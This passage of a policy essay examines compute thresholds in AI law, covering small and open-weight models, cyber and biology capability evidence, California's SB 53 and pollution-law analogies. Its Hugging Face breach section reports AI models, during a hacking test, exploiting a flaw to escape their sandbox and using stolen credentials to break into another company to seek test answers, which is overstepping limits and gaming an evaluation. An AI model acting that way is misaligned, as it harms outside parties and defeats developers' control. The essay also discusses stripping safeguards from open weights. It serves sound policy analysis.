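Training compute is a loose guide to severity, since more compute usually makes a model more capable. It has almost no connection with reach, which depends on whether the developer publishes the weights, how much memory the model needs and how much each answer costs. For the same compute, overtraining produces a somewhat less capable model that far more people can run, so it can lower severity while increasing reach.

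The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban accounts and repair weak safeguards, even if the model has hundreds of millions of users. A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up these options, as the UK government's AI Security Institute notes in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can remove the built-in safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

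### The hardware a copy needs

A model's weights take up N × b / 8 bytes, where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits per parameter. At 4 bits, a common level of compression, 27 billion parameters take up about 14 GB and 289 billion take up about 145 GB. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the total number of parameters, because the computer has to hold all of them even though each token uses only some.

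Running a model takes more memory than storing it. Epoch AI calculates that a 27-billion-parameter model stored in 4-bit form just fits on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory (22.4 GiB in binary units). In practice, 4-bit files average 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the weights take up 13.6 GiB. The model's working memory for 8,000 tokens of text takes another 6.6 GiB and other software about 2 GiB, which brings the total to 22.2 GiB. By the same calculation, the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and cost less than $2,500 in 2025, can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

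The table compares the two models from the opening example. The server has eight Nvidia A100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and the daily output is what they would produce at 10% of full speed. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations.

| | 27 billion parameters | 289 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 14 GB | 145 GB |
| Download time at 100 megabits per second | 18 minutes | 3.2 hours |
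| 32 GB gaming cards needed for the weights | 1 | 5 |
| Separate copies that fit in the server's memory | About 25 | 3 |
| Tokens the server can process in a day | 400 million | 37 million |
| Minimum cost per million tokens | $0.04 | $0.40 |

The costs are minimums because they assume that chips run as efficiently as in training. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an analysis by the security company AISLE, gives a price of $0.11 per million tokens for a model with 3.6 billion active parameters, more than 20 times the minimum for that size. The roughly tenfold cost ratio between the two models in the table is more reliable than the costs themselves.

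Consumer hardware is less adequate for long reasoning than it appears from these numbers. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which raises the working memory to about 15 GiB. A 27-billion-parameter model would then need nearly 31 GiB, slightly more than even the larger gaming card has. Users can compress the model further or move part of it to ordinary memory, but they lose quality or speed.

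A determined attacker can also use a model too large for a home computer by renting a server by the hour. AISI compared the cost of simulated cyberattacks of 100 million tokens each at the developers' advertised prices. One attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026 Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model, under the permissive MIT license. The model needs about 160 GB at 4 bits, which is too much for a home computer but fits easily on a rented server.

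Publishing a model's weights extends its reach more than making the model smaller does. A small model can also run without the cloud, so its users don't need an account with a company that might notice what they are doing, and they pay little more than the price of electricity to keep it running.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that every developer gets more performance from the same investment.

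In the formula of Ho and colleagues, C = k log F + b, where C is capability and F is compute, a year of better methods adds about 0.297 to b. A developer can use this gain to get higher capability from the same compute, or to get the same capability from a sixth of the compute. Since b rises for everyone, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute stays behind by the same amount of capability, which is equivalent to a delay of log 10 / log 6 years, or about 15 months.

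Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a dangerous "Capability X", which the largest investor reaches first. Further gains in efficiency bring it within reach of a developer with a moderate budget, but by then the same gains have helped the largest investor move well beyond it. On this account, a regulator who watches the biggest training runs should see new dangers early. They assume that developers use equally good methods and differ only in how much they invest. The delay before other developers reach a capability can be shorter if they distill a leader's model, or longer if the leader keeps its best methods secret.

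### How long diffusion takes

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best open models that fit on one top gaming graphics card lag behind the best models of any kind. It drew a trend line through each group's scores over time and measured the gap between the lines in months. The gap was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

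Small models also improved faster than frontier models on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year against 80. But Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The longest of the four lags fits that warning, since it comes from LM Arena, which relies on users' judgments.

Qwen3.8-27B suggests that the lag of 6 to 12 months still held in 2026. Alibaba released it six months after Claude Opus 4.6, and it did better than Opus 4.6 at using a computer but worse at command-line work and expert questions.

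Epoch AI found that open-weight models of any size lagged the leading models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it measured how long ago the leading model of any kind was last not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring the open model to have a higher estimated score raises the lag to six months. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

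Several of these models also illustrate how little a fixed compute threshold has to do with diffusion. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and its capability index:

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
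| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

All three closed models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and both open models fall below it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released eleven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outscored it with less than a fifth of the compute and came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh. The GPT-5 compute figure is speculative, the scores have wide margins of error, and the EU's broader way of counting compute might raise the open models' totals. Still, unlike Hooker's examples, these open models fall below a legal threshold and outperform models above it, though neither would fit on a gaming card.

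Measurements of hacking ability give similar lags. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks such as finding flaws in software or reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. In AISI's tests of open models from 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also puts the model's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, and its general ability near that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

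The gap may have stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* research list includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models by 6 to 7 months on a combined index of cyber benchmarks. However, Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their two figures do not reliably show a trend.

### Hacking with small and large open models

Very small models can do some hacking, but mostly at a beginner's level. In *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, Nordio and Lotto (2026) tested two of Google's Gemma 4 models, compressed to 4-bit precision so that each ran in less than 6 GB of memory. The tasks came from picoCTF, a security competition designed for high school students, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The better model solved 23% of the tasks in a single run.

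Nordio and Lotto then had one copy of the model plan strategies while fresh copies carried them out and reported back short summaries. This kept long records of failed commands from confusing the planner, and success rose to 39%. Running the model five times did about as well, at 41%, but used over 50% more tokens. A single attempt in this comparison succeeded 25% of the time, so the formula for independent attempts would predict 76% after five. That estimate was far too high because the model failed at many of the same tasks every time.

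AISLE makes a stronger case for small models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it presented as a major advance in finding and exploiting software flaws and considered too dangerous for public release. AISLE gave eight other models the relevant code for one of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight detected it, including one with just 3.6 billion active parameters. An open model with 5.1 billion active parameters also worked out most of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

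But handing a model the right piece of code removes much of the difficulty. Mythos Preview had to find the flaws among large amounts of code. Recognizing a flaw is also easier than building a working attack on it. AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that a well-designed system matters more than the model. Its test is good evidence that small models can help a skilled person who already knows where to look, but poor evidence that they let a novice do the whole job.

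*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested the model for its developers and found it of limited use for cyberattacks and well below other common open-weight models. The model often failed to produce output in the strict format that automated tools require. In a long attack, one malformed command can stop the whole attack.

Larger open models have produced the most worrying results. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 before stalling. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries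 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic's own comparison put GLM-5.3 close to it. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. On a separate test of taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, up from zero for GLM-5.2, and Mythos Preview succeeded 6% of the time.

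These tests are narrower than Epoch AI's cyber index, on which GLM-5.3 scores nearer to the closed models of early 2026. They also measure skills that Z.ai trained the model for. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the result risky enough to delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

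If exploit development followed the 6-to-12-month lag that Epoch AI found for consumer hardware, a model running on a gaming graphics card would match Mythos Preview sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. This is a guess based on general benchmarks. Very small models perform far below Mythos Preview, and the trend might not hold for a skill that requires long, error-free sequences of actions.

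### Evidence on biological weapons

The evidence of danger is weaker in biology. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially to estimate what someone could achieve by misusing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the tests, which included finding errors in laboratory protocols, troubleshooting virology experiments and answering questions that few experts could. The fine-tuned model did not reach the capability level OpenAI classes as high. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it scored highest among open models on some of the biology tests, but no open model was consistently ahead.

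OpenAI was deciding on its own release, and competing open models have improved since then. In late 2026, Reflection ran a newer test comparing its open model Beam with Kimi K3. Novices used one of the models to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could be used as a weapon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave them material help. This is weak evidence of safety because the trial was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, although a plan that is flawed on paper is unlikely to work in one.

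CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. The test measured willingness and detail rather than accuracy, so it is better evidence of the model's safeguards than of its knowledge.

Compact models may become dangerous in hacking before they do in biology. A computer can check attempted attacks on software automatically, but someone has to grow and handle a pathogen, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill. If Hooker is right about rare patterns, small models should also store less specialist knowledge, although they can look some of it up.

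### The case for watching the largest models first

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this evidence and still argue that regulators should concentrate on the frontier. The most severe new capabilities have appeared there first. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judges that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress toward a full attack, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2, probably the best open model in June 2026, scored 21%. A small model that reproduces last year's capabilities is also less surprising, because governments and companies have had a year to study them.

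AISI calls the interval between a closed model and its open equivalent "preparation time" for defenders. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in February 2026. Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. It later used Mythos Preview in the same way. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the rapid improvement to more capable models and to its own better methods for directing them and filtering out false reports. Defenders may therefore fix many flaws before an equally capable open model can exploit them.

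This advantage depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect users who update late, but the fixes themselves can reveal the flaws. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

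The early warning also works only if the law covers the models that provide it. Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months' warning, but Anthropic has disclosed that some of the 2026 models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A threshold above the compute used to train such models would let the developer decide whether to give any warning.

Small and open models also bring benefits that a rule aimed at reach could destroy. A clinic can analyze patient records without sending them to another company, and a researcher can study a model that its developer will never change or withdraw. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Epoch AI estimates that billions of people have access to a personal computer that could run such models, so the benefits could be shared as widely as the risks.

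Open models are also used for security work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Cisco released Antares, a family of open models for finding flaws in code, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, considers this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can.

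## Where to set the number: California's 10^26 and the proposals for 10^25

Two events in 2026 raised doubts about the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's. California's choice of threshold matters beyond the state because New York and Illinois adopted its definition. In *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

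### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan made the disclosure on December 4, in an article about ways to measure AI progress. The models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the frontier, and many of them used considerably less compute. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. SB 53 also counts this training, so the totals should be roughly comparable with the legal threshold.

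Kaplan credits better algorithms, which he says have contributed more than compute to recent growth in capabilities. He does not say that the models are small or that Anthropic overtrained them, and a model can stay below 10^26 FLOP without being small or overtrained. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the size of closed models, guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter. Training would then have used 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Such a model would have 17 times as many active parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, and Nesov thinks 60 tokens per parameter could be compute-optimal for such a mixture-of-experts model.

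In October 2025, soon after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major developers would probably cross the threshold soon. It also warned that more efficient training could produce riskier models below the threshold. Some developers may well have crossed it since. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, and Nesov suspects that the largest, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26.

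The disclosure matters for SB 53 because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above 10^26, but must publish transparency reports only for models above that threshold. A large developer could publish the safety framework the law requires and still release a model below 10^26 that advances the frontier, without having to report on it. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover most of these models, but it might not cover all of them, because "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 3 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^24.

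backslashN thinks the disclosure is also bad news for proposed international agreements that would restrain AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods get three times as much out of each operation, an equally capable model would now take 10^26. On those guesses, California's threshold covered the original with room to spare, but an equally good model trained today would sit right at the line.

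### The Hugging Face breach

The July incident began with an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved through OpenAI's internal research computers to one connected to the internet.

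By OpenAI's account, the models then reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. They broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

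SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these narrowly. Developers must report stolen or altered weights, or loss of control over a model, only if death or injury results. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior.

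No one reported deaths, injuries, or damage near the law's $1 billion threshold from the breach, so only the provision on deception could have applied. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is disputable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not ask the models to leave the sandbox. Even if the exclusion did not apply, a prosecutor would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

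McCandlish instead says that California's own review of the law attributes the gap to the compute threshold, which would mean that the models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is plausible, since Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers do not have to report even serious incidents if the model involved is below the threshold.

Both explanations can be correct, since the reporting duty applies only if the model is above the threshold and the incident is on the law's list. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have been enough to make OpenAI report the breach, because nobody was hurt. The list would have had to be broader, and if McCandlish is right that none of the models took more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have had to be lower too.

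The legislature could also close this gap without choosing a new number. SB 53 already encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less compute-intensive models, and an amendment could make those reports mandatory. The duty would then apply to any company that had ever trained a model above 10^26, as OpenAI probably had.

### What California's review recommends

SB 53 is narrow in scope partly because its sponsors had to address opposition to the bill. A committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025) lists the changes they made. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department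 of Technology makes yearly recommendations instead, so officials who think 10^26 is too high have to persuade the legislature.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, SB 1047, because he said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also starts at 10^26. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had asked the state to strengthen it after the breach. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, first told KQED that the law was still strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

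Newsom ordered a review that month. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, as well as AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security measures. The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

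The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out the main recommendations. The state would write baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) led with the emergency shutdown power.

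None of these headline recommendations sets a new compute figure, and they fit either explanation of the July gap. Broader incident reporting would address the harm test, and testing before release would cover models like the unreleased one involved in the breach. Under the announcement, the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies". If "all" is meant literally, the threshold would no longer determine which companies must meet those standards. If it means all the companies that SB 53 already covers, the threshold would matter more than it does now, because companies above it would face mandatory tests and possible shutdown orders instead of mainly disclosure requirements.

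The number is harder to choose if models above it must undergo independent testing at every stage. Under what the California Assembly calls the "very light-touch approach" of SB 53, the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to do some paperwork, so a low threshold adds fairly little burden. Independent testing would add much more per model. Heim and Koessler advise basing heavier restrictions on better evidence than compute. The state could do this by keeping a low threshold for notices and short reports, then using the results to decide which models need the full testing program.

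### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed federal legislation that would cover large developers' models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected in October 2026, when the draft was circulating in Congress. He said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He objected again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for a federal law. Sacks argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that compliance costs would burden small firms more than rich ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

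Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure weakened the first part of this argument. If most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many models at or near the frontier are less than ten times above a 10^25 threshold. The disclosure is also relevant to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that mainly burden its competitors. California's threshold exempts most of Anthropic's recent models from transparency reports, and a threshold of 10^25 would probably end that exemption. Anthropic could still gain overall, because it can afford compliance more easily than a startup can.

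Sacks has better support for the word "eventually". Renting the chips for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the same training run will cost about $1.9 million in 2028, which many startups can raise.

Supporters of the proposal reply that it applies only to large developers, so startups would be exempt whatever they spend on compute. But Sacks describes a bill that reaches far smaller companies, and the EconoTimes account of the draft does not mention a size condition. Much of the dispute depends on whether the final text contains one and how high it is. A $500 million revenue test like California's would exclude nearly all startups, while a test based on money raised or spent on computing could include many of them.

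A law can keep costs low for small firms without fully exempting them. If California lowered SB 53's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and changed nothing else, a startup above the new threshold would have only the lighter duties, such as a short transparency report, and would not face the law's civil penalty. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that requires audits or testing of every company above the threshold.

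### How many models each number would cover

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models above it by the end of 2028, according to median forecasts by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They forecast 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148). They also expect the number of new models crossing each threshold to rise every year.

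A count of models also overstates the number of companies, because a large developer may release several a year. Many of the additional models would come from companies that already have another model above 10^26 and have staff for this work. However, Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If the same is true for other developers, forecasts based on such estimates will also be too high, especially for the 10^26 threshold, since many recent models seem to fall just below it.

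Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would help only temporarily. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows sixfold each year. At that rate, the lower threshold would cover a given capability for about 15 months longer, and a legislature that wanted to keep covering it would then have to lower the threshold again.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date and covers every model within a factor of ten of it:

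T = F_max / 10

If the threshold is set relative to the compute of the largest training run so far, the median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, and developers far behind the leaders would no longer be covered, without any amendment to the law.

A relative threshold loses track of existing capabilities faster than a fixed one, however. Suppose the largest run today takes 10^27 FLOP, the largest run grows fivefold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability sixfold a year:

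| Years from now | A tenth of the largest run | Compute needed for a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The relative threshold rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls, so the ratio between them changes thirtyfold a year. A developer could reproduce today's best capability below the relative threshold after about 8 months. Doing so below a fixed threshold would take 15 months at 10^26 and 31 months at 10^25. A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants early warning of new dangers, but it is poor at limiting the spread of old ones.

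It also has practical problems. The number depends on a run that another company may be keeping secret, so developers could not work out whether the law would cover a planned model. The government would have to collect the figures and publish a threshold in advance, perhaps once a year. One unusually large run could also exempt every other developer. If a company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and models that had been at the frontier a month earlier would fall below it even though they were no safer.

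### Whether any of these numbers would catch a 27-billion-parameter model

Training a 27-billion-parameter model takes 1.62 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which determines how much data it would need to reach each threshold. The costs below again use Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, and the last column assumes that Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B on 36 trillion tokens, which would take 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Threshold | Cost of the chips | Tokens a 27-billion-parameter model would need | Qwen3.8-27B |
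|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $70,000 | 0.6 trillion | Above |
| 5 × 10^24 | $3.5 million | 31 trillion | Above |
| 10^25 | $7 million | 62 trillion | Below |
| 10^26 | $70 million | 617 trillion | Below |

Neither 10^26 nor 10^25 would cover the model on this assumption, and a tenth of a 10^27 run is 10^26, California's current threshold. Adding a size condition would not change this, because it can only narrow a law's coverage. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would cover models like most of Anthropic's but do little about compact ones.

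A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. It would narrowly miss gpt-oss-120b, which took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and miss DeepSeek-V3 by a wider margin. The Carnegie Endowment cited DeepSeek's 2025 models as its example of risk below California's threshold, because government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model as good as Qwen3.8-27B would take about 10^24 FLOP to train a year later, so this threshold would soon be too high as well.

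Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would cover nearly every serious language model, including many from universities and small firms. The EU can start its lower tier there because that tier's duties are light. Requiring safety tests at the same threshold would impose them on models that cost thousands of dollars to train as well as on those that cost billions.

### Lower thresholds for biology

The case for a low threshold is stronger for models trained on a narrow field. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. A model trained only on DNA or proteins can become unusually good at designing or altering biological sequences with far less compute than a language model would need, because none of its training goes to unrelated material such as recipes or legal contracts.

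The largest such models are well below the general thresholds. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the usual formula, its training compute was 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22% of the EU's upper threshold and 2% of California's. It would also fall outside the EU's indicative test for a general-purpose model because it generates DNA sequences instead of language or images.

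A threshold of 10^23 for biological data would cover compact models too. One with 7 billion parameters would cross it after training on 2.4 trillion DNA letters, about a quarter of what Evo 2 used. The threshold would affect few developers compared with a general threshold at the same level, but many of them would be university groups and nonprofits. Because the chip cost of such a training run would be about $70,000, the duties would have to be light, such as a notice to the government and a description of the data.

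Even in biology, training compute misses much of what determines a model's risk. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, to limit misuse. Another group could use the same amount of compute on those genomes and get a much more worrying model. A rule could therefore add a condition about the kind of sequences used. The 2023 order's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP was also weak because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of it on biological sequences, would have used 2 × 10^24 FLOP on biology, twenty times that threshold, without being covered by it.

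Hacking is harder to treat this way, although compact models may become dangerous there first. Most of the relevant training data is ordinary code, which nearly all language models learn from, so a low threshold could not single out a separate group of hacking models. Counting only the compute spent on practice attacks would also be difficult, because even millions of attempts can take less than 1% of a compact model's pretraining compute, and training a model to fix software flaws can look much the same as training it to exploit them.

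## Emissions rules: small sources, potential emissions and size-based standards

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, finds thresholds in nearly every field of policy. Pollution law is an especially useful comparison for small AI models because its regulators have spent decades dealing with plants that stay just under a threshold and with small polluters that together do a lot of damage.

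When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses ecological risk, it first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a thorough assessment only if it does. Heim and Koessler want training compute to serve as a first check of the same kind. Their comparison makes compute look like a more direct measure of risk than it is, because a concentration measures the harmful substance itself, while training compute measures only what went into a model.

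The other comparisons here, with the rules on hazardous pollutants, greenhouse gases, European industrial sites and car weights, are inferred from those rules and not from the AI literature. They all share a basic weakness, because a factory emits pollution year after year and regulators can keep measuring it, while a developer uses training compute once.

### What a plant could emit

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, covers almost 190 hazardous pollutants, such as benzene. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) defines a plant as a "major source" if it emits, or has the potential to emit, at least 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons of any combination. The total includes emissions from everything on one continuous site under common control. EPA can set a lower threshold for a pollutant that is especially potent or persistent. Major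 sources must meet strict standards, which for existing plants generally have to match the average of the best-performing 12%.

A plant's potential to emit is the most it could release if it ran at full capacity all year. For a plant that releases r pounds an hour, the potential in tons a year is:

8,760 × r / 2,000

Suppose a furniture factory releases 5 pounds of toluene an hour from its coating line and runs the line for 2,000 hours a year. It emits only 5 tons, but its potential emissions are 21.9 tons, so it is a major source. If the factory accepts an enforceable limit of 3,900 hours a year, its potential falls to 9.75 tons and it avoids the strict standards. Such a plant is a "synthetic minor" source because a legal limit, rather than the size of its equipment, keeps it below the threshold. The Code of Federal Regulations (40 CFR 71.2) refers to an emissions cap "that the source has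 assumed to avoid an applicable requirement". A filter can also lower a plant's potential if the requirement to use it is enforceable.

Similarly, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act can both apply before a training run reaches the threshold.

The rule on filters is more relevant to small models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its built-in safeguards, so a regulator should judge the model by what it can do without them, just as it would disregard a filter that a plant's owner may switch off at will. OpenAI did something close to this when it adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. A closed model's safeguards could earn some credit if the developer were legally required to maintain them. The European Commission gives no such credit when it decides whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier, so the EU has no equivalent of a synthetic minor source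 for models.

A binding limit on training compute would do much less than a limit on a factory's hours. The factory's limit directly reduces its pollution, but a model that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is almost as capable as one trained with 10^25. If the developer then publishes the weights, someone else can continue the training without being bound by the limit. An enforceable commitment to keep the weights private would be more like the factory's limit, because it would restrict how people use the model after training.

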